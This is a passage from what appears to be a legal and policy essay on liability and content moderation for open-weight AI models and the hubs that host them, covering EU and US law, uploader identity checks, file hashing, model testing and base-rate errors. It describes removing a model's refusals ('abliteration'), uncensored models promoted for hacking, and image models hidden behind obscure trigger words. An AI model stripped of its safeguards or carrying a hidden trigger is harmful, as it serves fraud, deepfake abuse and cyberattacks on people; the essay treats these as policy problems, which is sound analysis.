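Even a claim against a commercial supplier would fail for many of the harms people fear from AI. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data, but not purely financial loss or invasion of privacy by itself. A pensioner who sends their savings to a fraudster using a cloned voice would have no claim. A girl whose classmates pass round a fake nude of her would need medical evidence of psychological harm. If a virus written with a model destroyed people's files, a family could claim for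 its photographs, but a company could not claim for its business records.

It may also be hard to call such a model defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse. The recitals mention a machine operator who loses concentration, which is very different from a deliberate crime. The maker of a nudifier could say that it worked as intended. A victim could reply that the test is what safety the public at large is entitled to expect, and that the public includes the people in the photographs. If the victim wins that argument, the supplier can't reduce its liability by pointing out that a user also did wrong.

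Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially takes on the manufacturer's liability. Unless other safety rules set the threshold, a modification is substantial only if it creates a new danger or increases an existing one, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee the change. Removing a model's refusals makes it more dangerous, but it may not count as substantial if the developer foresaw it. Developers of open-weight models often do, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss.

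A manufacturer's control also extends to modifications that it "authorises or consents to". An open licence expressly lets people modify the model, so a victim could argue that the original laboratory is still liable for what others do to it. The laboratory would reply that general permission to modify a model isn't consent to any particular change. No court has yet had the chance to decide the question.

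The directive is clearer about companies that build products on free models. If a business puts a hobbyist's free software into a commercial product, the business, not the hobbyist, is liable for defects in that software. This rule also covers software that customers use over the internet. The rule gives victims a solvent defendant when a legitimate company is careless about the models it uses, but it is less useful against a nudifier whose operator is also anonymous.

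### American rules for a missing manufacturer

Under the traditional American rule, any business that sells a defective product is strictly liable for the harm the product causes, even if the business had no part in making it. Many states now exempt sellers that didn't make the product, unless the victim can't sue the manufacturer or collect from it. In Texas, a seller can be liable if the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction. In Washington state, a seller can also be liable if the victim would very probably be unable to enforce a judgment against any manufacturer. If Colorado's courts have no jurisdiction over the manufacturer, the state's law treats the main distributor or seller they can reach as the manufacturer.

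All these rules require a seller, and American courts have disagreed about whether an online marketplace is one. In Texas, a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control that a third party in China had sold through Amazon. Amazon had stored the remote, delivered it and processed the payment, but the Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Amazon was not a seller because it had never owned the remote. A California appeals court, however, had ruled in 2020 that Amazon could be strictly liable for a replacement laptop battery that exploded and burned a customer, because Amazon had played a central role in the sale. The battery's seller, a Hong Kong company trading on Amazon under another name, never appeared in court.

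A free model hub is further from being a seller than Amazon was in either case, since it doesn't take payment for the file. The model's developer may not be a seller either. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* points out that American product liability applies only to products that someone sells or otherwise distributes commercially. It gives the hypothetical example of a teenager who downloads a model from an online repository and, because the developer hadn't tested it properly, is urged by the model to self-harm and does so. Product liability arguably applies if the developer released the model to gain a commercial advantage, but almost certainly doesn't if it had no such motive.

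Courts have not settled whether a model is a product. In 2025, a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide. Other courts have divided over similar claims about social media.

Ordinary negligence has a wider scope. It can apply to a free release, and even to a developer whose poor security lets an insider steal the weights, as Ramakrishnan notes. But a negligence claim against the developer doesn't help a victim who can't find the developer. The hub is a more promising defendant if it has its own duty of care, but whether it should have one is disputed.

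### A representative in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires a developer outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there before placing a general-purpose model on the market, so that someone in the EU answers to regulators. A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks, such as a large language model. The representative checks that the developer has written the required technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years, and deals with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

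Such a representative might also help victims, since the Product Liability Directive includes authorised representatives among those who can be sued in the manufacturer's place. The Directive defines an authorised representative as anyone in the EU with a written mandate from a manufacturer to carry out specified tasks, which seems to describe this job. A careful representative would presumably charge for the risk of liability or ask the developer to insure against it.

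However, many open-weight developers don't need a representative. The exemption applies if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if the developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption has several limits:

- The developer must not charge for the model or make money from it in other ways. Putting it on an open repository does not in itself count as making money.
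- The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.
- The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Under the last limit, the rule still covers the largest models from companies such as Alibaba if they pass the threshold. A regulator could find these companies anyway.

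Another reason most fine-tunes fall outside the duty is that they take too little computing. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the threshold would be 10²⁴. An uncensored version made with a thousandth of the original computing would take 3 × 10²¹, less than a three-hundredth of the threshold.

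A hub has no duty to check whether a general-purpose model has a representative. The AI Act requires importers and distributors to carry out checks on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but not on general-purpose models. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but by then other people may have their own copies.

### The ban on nudification systems

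Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned AI systems for "nudification", the making of sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material too. Like the Act's other prohibited practices, these carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules, but not from these prohibitions.

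The EU AI Act's prohibitions apply to those who place a banned system on the market, put it into service or use it. They clearly cover a company that runs a nudifier site for European customers. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so the prohibitions do not cover a schoolboy who uses the site on a classmate's photograph, though criminal law may still apply to him.

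The ban applies less clearly to a hub that stores a nudification model. The Act distinguishes models from AI systems, and a model usually needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A file of weights alone may therefore fall outside a ban on systems, while a page that lets visitors try the model in their browser looks much more like a system. Web hosts and payment companies neither supply the banned system nor use it, so the ban doesn't bind them directly.

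A ban on a service can still affect web hosts indirectly, because a host that learns of the unlawful service may lose its legal protection if it does nothing. A victim or campaign group can then complain about the site itself, without having to show that a particular picture broke the law. This may be more useful than the fines, which have little effect on an operator who is anonymous or has no money.

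### What protects the host

The protection a host can lose in this way comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online intermediaries. Under this safe harbour, a host is not liable for unlawful material that it stores at a user's request and doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. Governments can't impose a general duty on hosts to monitor everything they store.

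Hosts must also provide an easy way to report unlawful material. A report gives the host knowledge if it is detailed enough for a careful host to see that the material is unlawful without a close legal examination. A complaint that a model named after a particular actress makes nude images of her might pass that test, but a complaint that a general language model could help fraudsters almost certainly wouldn't. Losing the safe harbour doesn't automatically make a host liable, because the victim must still show that the host broke a law.

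The DSA also requires online marketplaces where consumers buy from traders to collect each trader's name, address, telephone number, email address, payment account details, and a copy of an identity document or similar proof. Marketplaces must make their best efforts to check that this information is reliable, and must suspend traders who don't provide it. Small platforms are exempt.

The rule covers someone who sells €5 phone cases as a business, but not someone who gives away an uncensored model as a hobby. A court or authority can order a hub to hand over information about an uploader, but only information the hub has already collected for its service. If the uploader signed up with a throwaway email address, the hub may have little else to hand over.

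American law protects hosts more strongly than European law does. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996 to override the *Prodigy* decision, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Unlike in Europe, the host generally keeps this protection even after it receives a complaint. The main exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property.

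Whether Section 230 covers models is an open question. On one view, a model is just a file that a user uploads, like a video or an essay. *Code as Content* (Cheng, 2025) similarly describes the code-sharing site GitHub as a host of user-generated content, and argues that lawmakers have not given such platforms enough thought.

A federal court in California took a similar approach to software in 2022, in a suit by customers against Apple over casino-style games in its App Store. The court ruled that Section 230 protected Apple for hosting the games, because other companies had made them, but not for processing payments for virtual chips, which was Apple's own conduct. By the same reasoning, a hub could be immune for storing a model but not for selling access to it.

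On the other view, a model is a tool. A victim of a fake nude is complaining that the hub supplied a machine for making the picture, not that it published a false or offensive statement, and most people who download the file will never read the numbers in it. In the exploding battery case, the California court denied Amazon the protection of Section 230 because the claim rested on Amazon's part in selling the battery, not on what the product page said. Similarly, in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue Snapchat's owner over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash.

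Neither case settles whether a hub is liable. Amazon helped sell a physical object and Snapchat's owner designed the filter, whereas a hub usually does not help design an uploader's model. The hub has the better argument if it only stored and delivered the file, but its position is weaker if it altered the model, recommended it for a harmful use or ran it for visitors.

### What the Take It Down Act leaves out

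Congress has placed one direct requirement on platforms over fake nudes, through the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime, subject to certain conditions, to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made images. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal requirement.

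The removal duty covers images but not the tools used to make them. Suppose an uploader illustrates a model's page with fake nudes of a singer. If the hub is a covered platform, the singer can have the pictures removed within two days. But the model that made them contains no picture in the legal sense, so the hub could leave it up for others to download. The Act also doesn't ban nudifier sites, and someone who makes an image without publishing it or threatening to publish it commits no offence under the Act.

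The person in the image, or someone acting for them, must also make the request. This is reasonable for images, since a platform often can't tell whether an adult consented. But the victim has to find each image first, and a new image requires a new request even if it comes from the same model.

### Should openness be a defence?

Many of these gaps reflect a view that people who give software away should not have to pay when it goes wrong. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) cites a review of legal scholarship that found no article in favour of making open-source developers liable. Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that this view is mistaken by comparing free software with donated food and blood.

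Under traditional American law, a charity that serves contaminated soup can be liable even if the soup was free. Legislators later protected food donors, but donors can still be liable for serious carelessness. Blood banks are exempt from strict liability in most states but still have to take care. In both fields, legislators had good reasons to encourage generosity but did not grant full immunity. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) extends the argument to AI models. It traces the special treatment of open source to the old idea that charities should be immune from lawsuits, which courts have largely abandoned.

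Choi proposes making contributors to ordinary software liable for negligence, even though many have no money or are beyond a court's reach. One reason is that more careful habits might spread among those who do have something to lose. Another is that courts sometimes require a wrong by someone else before they hold a third party responsible.

The more important proposal would give hosting platforms, which Choi calls "code banks", a duty of care separate from that of their users. This duty might include verifying contributors' identities, scanning code for known weaknesses and warning when a project's maintainers have abandoned it. Choi likens contributing code to driving, which people may do on certain conditions, rather than to speaking, which is a right. People who refused to identify themselves could still publish on their own websites or on less reputable platforms, but their code would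 reach fewer users.

Researchers would keep a safe harbour in which they could share experimental code on separate platforms that clearly mark it as unsuitable for real products. The most sensitive code might be available only to people with suitable credentials.

The XZ Utils case shows both the appeal and the weakness of identity checks. XZ Utils, a compression tool on hundreds of millions of computers, had only one maintainer, an unpaid volunteer. From 2021 a contributor using the name JiaT75 gained the volunteer's trust, while other unknown accounts pressed for a change of control. JiaT75 was eventually allowed to make changes and in February 2024 added a hidden way for attackers to get in. Another volunteer noticed it by chance before it spread widely. An identity check might have stopped a lone impostor, but security researchers suspect that a hacking group invented JiaT75, and such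 a group could probably have obtained false documents.

Choi's proposal also suits careless code better than deliberately uncensored models. A platform can scan a program for known flaws, but an uncensored model has no such flaw, because it does what its maker wanted. Identity checks are the duty Choi suggests that carries over most easily to a model hub. Blood bank cases offer a partial precedent for whether to disclose the names. Some courts refused to let infected patients find out who had donated the blood, for fear of discouraging donors or invading their privacy, but more recent decisions have been more willing to allow it.

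Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma say in *Untangling AI Openness* that current American law rewards the wrong behaviour. Developers who publish weights "as is" can disclaim responsibility in the licence and argue that they had no control over what happened next, but those who publish safety tests and records of failures give victims evidence to use in court. Publishing weights "as is" may therefore carry the least legal risk, even though nobody can reverse the release.

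But they warn that broader liability could destroy small projects. A large company can treat a lawsuit as a business expense, while a volunteer team may have to shut down even if it would eventually win. They also consider making hosts liable for misuse the hosts could have foreseen and prevented, but worry that this would discourage companies from providing essential services. They also consider requiring people who use open models to read the available safety information first, with more effort expected for riskier uses. That could improve a hospital's choice of model, but it would not restrain someone who wants an uncensored one.

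An earlier draft of the article, *Unbundling AI Openness*, sided more firmly with developers. It argued that open-source developers should never face heavier burdens than closed ones, and praised the EU for excluding non-commercial software from product liability. It also criticised SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, for holding developers responsible for versions of their models that others had altered. It argued that any liability should fall on organisations according to their capacity, and not on individual contributors.

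Others want to protect developers in similar ways. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* criticises efforts in California, New York and other states to make developers liable when other people misuse or modify their models. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, recommends "risk-tiered liability shields", or protection from lawsuits that depends on how risky the model is.

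These arguments are strongest for a volunteer who publishes a useful model in good faith. They are weaker for a large hub, which can afford lawyers and spread the cost of a check over millions of files. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, doubt that one rule will suit all AI, whether it treats AI as a product, a service or something that deserves immunity like Section 230's. Lawmakers could, for example, keep hobbyists exempt from strict liability and still require hubs, like shops, to name a supplier or pay.

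## Model hubs as stores of files

GPT-4chan, the model that Yannic Kilcher trained on 4chan posts in 2022, was close to the easiest case a hub could face. Kilcher used his real name, the title made clear what kind of model it was, and anyone could try it in the browser. One graduate student tested it four times with harmless tweets. In the first test, the model produced a racial slur, and in the third it expanded a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

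Hugging Face still had trouble deciding what to do. According to Gorwa and Veale, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, commented on the model's public page three days after the upload, calling the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". But he offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser demo and one-click deployment, so that running it would take some technical skill. The staff later decided to block it completely. One anonymous user protested that "a model is a tool".

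Gorwa and Veale agree that models are tools, and think this makes them harder to moderate than posts or videos. A hateful video upsets the people who see it, but someone can connect a hateful model to an automated system that keeps producing new abuse. A model can also reproduce parts of its training data, which makes it content as well as a tool, so a copyright holder may object to the file itself.

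Their case studies cover three companies that were working out their own rules with little guidance from the law. GitHub had already faced hacking tools used by both security researchers and criminals before it had to deal with deepfake software. Civitai had to decide what to do about sexual images of real people and copies of protected work. Hugging Face relied partly on licences, which set developers' conditions for using their models. Its decisions could look arbitrary from outside. For example, the technology news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face had removed models that made Xi Jinping sing but not similar ones of Joe Biden.

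### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face now has a written content policy, dated April 2025 in the copy kept by ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. It bans sexual material involving minors, sexual content made without explicit consent, content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access" to computer systems, and unlawful content generally. The company can remove a model, block access to it, or suspend the uploader's account, and uploaders can complain about a decision. It can also act case by case on risks that the policy doesn't list. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* presents consent as the principle behind many of these rules.

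One clause requires that, before uploading content, users take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The archive lists this clause under duties for Australian users, and an anonymous uploader loses very little by ignoring it.

Several of these rules depend on what the uploader designed the model to do. A hub can't observe that directly, but it has the file, the accompanying text and the account that posted them, and it can run the model.

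### Checking who the uploader is

Hugging Face's terms make users "solely responsible" for what they post, which doesn't help a victim who can't find the user. An identity check would reveal nothing about the file, but it would supply a name and might stop a student from uploading a model they trained on a classmate's photographs.

The direct cost depends on whom the hub checks. Nvidia's chief executive says in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) that the hub has more than 18 million users. If a check cost $2, checking all of them would cost $36 million, almost a quarter of the hub's annual revenue, which Estrada (2026) reported in Fortune as roughly $150 million. But most users probably only download. If one in twenty uploads anything, checking only the uploaders would cost $1.8 million.

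A hub could also wait to verify an uploader until their model becomes popular. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers the 200 most downloaded models in each week from June 2020 to August 2025. Many models stayed popular for months, so there were only 2,875 in total, but they accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face could have covered about half of its downloads by verifying fewer than 3,000 uploaders, many of them well-known companies. This would help with high-volume harms such as fake nudes and fraud, but not with a model that is dangerous even if only one person has it.

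The greater harm would be to people with honest reasons to use a pseudonym. A security researcher may publish an uncensored model to help others test their filters, and not want an employer or a stalker to find it. The Chinese government has blocked Hugging Face, so a researcher in China who gets around the block may be unwilling to give the site a copy of their passport. Stored documents can also leak, and AI agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026. An outside firm could reduce these risks by checking the document, telling the hub only that the person is real, and releasing the name if a court orders it. Researchers would then have to trust that firm and the courts that could give it orders.

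Nobody knows how many uploaders would leave. The best evidence on how they react to rules comes from Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026), who interviewed 19 people in the United States who make image models for their own interest for *Policy or Community?*. Twelve released models in private groups on the chat service Discord, and six of those released them nowhere else. The researchers recruited partly through Discord, so the share among all such hobbyists is probably lower. Still, many hobbyists can already publish their models without a hub checking their identity.

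The creators mostly supported rules against explicit harms, but they had built on other people's models and had no clear way to verify that their own were safe. They relied on their own judgement and user feedback, and community norms shaped their sense of responsibility more than the platforms' written policies did. They also wanted protection for their own work. Hubs promote watermarks and credits to make models easier to trace, and creators used them to build a reputation and protect themselves.

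This suggests that a pseudonym can provide some of the accountability of a legal name. A creator who has spent two years building a following under one username has something to lose if the hub closes the account, even if no court could find them. A hub could give established accounts more freedom and review uploads from new accounts before publishing them. This would delay honest newcomers and would not give victims anyone to sue.

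### Reading the description

Software can read names, tags and descriptions cheaply. If a language model could assess each description for a tenth of a cent, assessing 2.9 million of them would cost $2,900.

For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Will Hawkins and two colleagues collected the models that Civitai's users had tagged "Celebrity", and separately examined popular image models on both Civitai and Hugging Face. They identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for imitating real people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded these almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads each. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. In a closer study of 2,000 such models, 96% imitated women, and nothing suggested that any of the women had consented.

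The researchers relied on what uploaders had written, including words such as "porn" in the description, and generated no images, so their figures reflect what people advertised, not what each model could do. They could also count only public models. But most uploaders had named the person, even though the researchers found that such models broke the platforms' terms. Civitai could have run the same search long before its 2025 ban on such models. 404 Media later found thousands of the banned models re-uploaded to Hugging Face.

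A simple word search misses more discreet uploaders. Some models in the Oxford study were named after a character instead of the actor, such as "Walter White" for Bryan Cranston. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes a video model of an actress whose file name didn't mention pornography, but whose directory was full of models plainly made for it. A reviewer who looked at the whole directory would have understood its purpose. GitHub says it judges a project in context, including how its makers have configured and marketed it. That takes longer than a word search, and a careful uploader can also keep revealing details out of the context.

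Uncensored language models pose a different difficulty because their descriptions are often accurate. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Abliteration disables the part of a model that triggers refusals. The tag indicates that the model will probably answer harmful requests, but not what the person who altered it intended it for. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine". GitHub has told users that its rules generally allow uncensored models for research, but not projects specifically for making disinformation or non-consensual intimate images.

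In early October, Hugging Face removed one such model, a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. It left up the same uploader's other uncensored models, including another version of GLM-5.3. It also left up models that other makers promoted for hacking, including one whose maker claimed it had produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

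A model's abilities matter as well as its label. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its restrictions. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the restrictions themselves, but he sees offering everyone models with the restrictions already removed as different.

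If Hugging Face acted because of the name, the uploader could post the same file under a blander one. A rule against such names still has some value, because people find these models by searching for words like "uncensored", and a model listed without them will reach fewer casual users. But the rule also penalises honest labelling. If a hub removes only the honestly labelled models, its labels will gradually become less useful to everyone, including its own reviewers.

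### Comparing the file with known files

A hub can compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, from every file and compare it with the hashes of files it has banned. This check reliably catches someone who uploads a banned file again unchanged. It takes very little computing, and two different files practically never produce the same hash.

But changing a single number in the file changes its fingerprint. Many people change files for ordinary reasons, such as compressing a model to fit smaller computers or converting it for other software. One uncensored model may therefore exist in a dozen versions, and a reviewer has to find each one before its fingerprint can go on the list. Someone also has to decide which models belong on the list. If several hubs shared it, one hub's mistake would remove a lawful model from all of them.

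Most models that imitate a particular person raise a further problem, because they are small additions to a general image model. Their makers use a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A general model contains large grids of numbers, and LoRA leaves each grid W as it was and learns two much thinner grids, B and A. Whoever runs the model then uses

W + BA

in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a thickness of 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. The uploader publishes only B and A. The general model on the hub remains unchanged and lawful, and the small file does nothing until somebody combines the two.

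Hawkins and colleagues found that making such an addition takes as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes, and a home computer with a powerful graphics card. A person whose file the hub has banned can train another, which will not match anything on the list.

If the hub looked for similar files instead of identical ones, it would flag both an uncensored model and the lawful model it came from, because the two share nearly all their numbers. Similarity is more useful for showing a reviewer which model an upload descends from than for deciding whether to ban it.

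Hugging Face already runs one automatic check on files. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, notes that the security firm Protect AI scans models there for malicious code and that users can see the results before downloading. The scan protects the downloader's computer. A model that writes viruses for its users would pass, because the file itself doesn't contain a virus. But the scan shows that a hub can automatically check a very large number of files.

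### Testing what the model does

A hub could run a model to check it, since the uploader's description may be misleading. For a language model, the hub could send a hundred plainly harmful requests and count the refusals. This would quickly identify most uncensored models, but it would also flag many ordinary research models, because developers often publish an early version that they haven't yet trained to refuse anything.

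Testing whether a model is capable of serious harm is harder. Suppose a model can write a working exploit in 12% of attempts, as GLM-5.3 could, and that each attempt is independent. A tester who made ten attempts would have about a 28% chance (0.88¹⁰) of seeing only failures and could wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability. With thirty attempts, that chance falls to about 2%, but each attempt may need a prepared target and a long run on expensive chips. Testing every model on Hugging Face would cost about $2.9 million at $1 a model. At $20 a model, it would cost $58 million, more than a third of the company's revenue.

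A hub could again use popularity to decide what to test first, but it would do better to test original models thoroughly and assume that models derived from them have the same capabilities, because removing refusals doesn't usually add new ones. That assumption is less safe for a model that has been trained further on specialised material, such as exploit code.

A hub that suspects someone trained an image model on images of child abuse can't simply prompt the model for such images, because generating them may be a crime. The uploader may also have set the model to produce them only in response to an obscure word that no tester would think to try. Budd, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, propose ways to examine a model's weights and internal activity without generating an image. They call the approach promising but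 leave controlled experiments to future work, so a hub can't rely on it yet.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a very good test can flag more harmless models than harmful ones when harmful models are rare. Hugging Face hosted over 2.9 million models in July 2026 (Bouchaud and Semenzin, *Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). If 10,000 of them were harmful, a test that caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would flag 9,500 harmful models and about 58,000 harmless ones.

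| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful models | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Other models | 57,800 | 2,832,200 | 2,890,000 |
| All models | 67,300 | 2,832,700 | 2,900,000 |

The share of flags that are right is

9,500 / (9,500 + 57,800) ≈ 14%,

or about one in seven. The test makes few mistakes per model, but it examines 289 harmless models for every harmful one. If the hub deleted everything the test flagged, it would delete about six lawful models for each harmful one, and 500 harmful models would remain.

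People could review the flags before the hub acted. At half an hour each, 67,300 flags would take 33,650 hours, or about 19 people working for a year. A company with $150 million in revenue could pay for that. Hugging Face also grew from about 1.9 million models in August 2025 to 2.9 million the following July, or roughly 90,000 a month. At the same rates, new uploads would produce about 2,100 flags a month, enough work for about seven reviewers. The base-rate problem is therefore a strong argument against automatic deletion but a much weaker one against screening.

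The reviewers' job would be difficult, though. A person can see in half a minute that a model makes nude pictures of a named singer, but may need more than half an hour to decide whether a chemistry model is too dangerous to publish. Few people are qualified to make that second decision.

A second test would help if it made different mistakes from the first. Suppose it has the same accuracy and examines only the flagged models. It would keep 9,025 of the harmful ones and only 1,156 of the others, so almost nine in ten of the remaining flags would be right. However, the two tests together would miss 975 harmful models, compared with 500 for the first test alone. In practice, the improvement would be smaller, because both tests tend to misclassify the same models. For example, any automatic test may wrongly flag a model that researchers built to recognise hate speech.

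The hub could also start with groups of models in which harmful ones are more common. If half the models in a group were harmful, the same test would be right about 98% of the time. Models tagged with both a real person's name and a sexual term might be such a group. This calculation is less helpful for uncensored language models, because people disagree about which of them are harmful, and a more accurate test won't settle that.

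### Restricting downloads

A hub can compromise between deleting a model and leaving it open to everyone, as Delangue first offered Kilcher. Hugging Face also lets uploaders require users to accept conditions before they can get the files, and the uploader of the removed hacking model did this with another uncensored version. This may deter a few curious people, but it is a strange safeguard when the uploader is the person the hub should be worried about.

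The hub could itself require people who download certain models to verify their identity or show a university affiliation. That would stop most casual misuse, and the record of who downloaded a model might deter further misuse. But a single approved downloader can still pass the file on, as the LLaMA leak showed.

Gates can also break software. Much of a hub's traffic comes from programs that fetch models automatically, with nobody present to fill in a form. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, which downloads one small Meta model in its routine tests. If a hub suddenly gated a widely used model, programs that depend on it could stop working, even for people unaware of the dispute.

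A gate is probably most useful while a flagged model awaits review. If the model is lawful, a three-day hold only delays its release, while a wrong deletion may do much more harm, especially if the uploader is a hobbyist who doesn't bother to appeal. A hold on a new upload can also do the most good, because it comes before copies have spread.

Labels are weaker still. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which helps people avoid violent or sexual material they didn't ask for, but people looking for that material can also use the tag to find it.

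### Removing the model

A hub can remove a model quickly, and removal works well on the hub itself. The page disappears from search results, links to it stop working, and people browsing the hub no longer see the model. But people who already downloaded it still have it, so removing a file after a month mostly helps people who might have found it later.

Most removals depend on somebody noticing a harmful model. Hugging Face lets users flag models, but the people who see a harmful one often went looking for it and have no reason to complain. A woman may never learn that somebody has used her face in a model. Journalists and campaign groups find some of the models that users don't flag, but they probably focus more on those depicting celebrities and politicians.

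Acting against an uploader's account may do more than acting against a single model. An uploader who loses one file out of thirty can carry on almost as before. Closing the account also removes the other files and the uploader's following, so even an uploader using a pseudonym has more to lose. But closure is a much harsher penalty for a mistake. Some repackagers on Hugging Face have thousands of mostly ordinary models, and closing such an account over one bad file would disrupt everyone who uses the rest. A hub could warn first, then block new uploads, and close the account only after repeated violations.

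Publishing reasons for removals would also help. When Hugging Face removes one hacking model without explanation and leaves several similar ones up, other uploaders can't tell what the rule is. Cautious uploaders may hold back lawful work, and others learn only that the removed model's name was too explicit.

### How much passes through one hub

This matters more if most models are shared through the same hub. *Economies of Open Intelligence* says Hugging Face has been the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. Huang said that it held more than 3 million models in September 2026 and that over 200,000 companies used it.

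That makes Hugging Face a chokepoint for ordinary users, but its exact share is unknown. The study uses Hugging Face's own records, so it can't show how many people get models elsewhere. It counts at most one download per user per model per day, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the model. Civitai mattered far more than Hugging Face for deepfakes of real people until it banned them, so a rule that covered only the largest hub would have missed most of the models Hawkins and colleagues found.

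Downloads are also somewhat concentrated within the hub. Among models created in the year to August 2025, one account that repackages other developers' models for the program LM Studio received 16.4% of downloads, more than DeepSeek's own account. Large repackagers like this one choose which models to convert, and many people get models through them without visiting the original page. A hub could ask a few dozen such accounts to check what they repackage. These accounts would be easier to identify than the original uploaders and would have more to lose.

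### What Nvidia's purchase would change

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its annual revenue. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the sale still needed regulators' approval as of 4 December.

If Nvidia buys Hugging Face, a victim might still be able to collect only from Hugging Face's own assets, unless Nvidia itself took part in the decision that caused the harm. The law doesn't normally make a parent company answer for its subsidiary's debts, and the plan is for Hugging Face to remain independent. Nvidia could pay for almost anything, but Hugging Face, with $150 million in revenue, could struggle to pay for a serious harm, which is the problem Shavell described. The risk of liability gives Nvidia some reason to stay out of decisions about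 individual models, even if it could make those decisions better.

The purchase could also change how much the hub gains from its users. Hamdani's overcautious host gets little of the benefit from lawful use, but Nvidia would get more, since people who run open models need chips. The free host in the earlier example lost $0.50 per user under strict liability, even with a check, so it refused to serve them. If each user also brought the owner $1 of profit from chips, the owner would gain $0.50 per user and keep the hub open.

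Without liability, the same profit gives Nvidia a reason to leave uncensored models up. They need the same chips as any other model, so Nvidia would lose a little business each time the hub removed a popular one. The loss per model is presumably tiny, and bad publicity would cost far more. Still, a company that profits when more people run open models seems unlikely to volunteer to reduce their number.

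Nvidia would also be judging its competitors' models. It has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face, and Huang calls the company the largest contributor there. If the hub held back a rival's model for a safety review, the rival would ask whether Nvidia's own models had gone through the same review. Written standards and a way to appeal to an outside body would therefore matter more after the sale than before it.

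Huang has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to models from every developer and won't require Nvidia's chips. Delangue told reporters that the deal would spread power in AI more widely by strengthening open models against the companies that sell access to closed ones, according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*. The US Justice Department has asked whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use the hub to hurt rivals, as Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

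In his announcement, Huang says that Nvidia can help improve safety and the evaluation of models, so it might pay for testing that Hugging Face could hardly afford alone. He doesn't mention checks on uploaders. The Justice Department's reported questions are about competition, so regulators could approve the sale without asking for such checks.

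## Services that run a model for the visitor

Visitors to Hugging Face can use many models without downloading them. They upload a photograph or type a request on a web page, and a computer elsewhere runs the model and sends back the result. The operator of such a service can do much more to prevent misuse than a hub that only distributes files.

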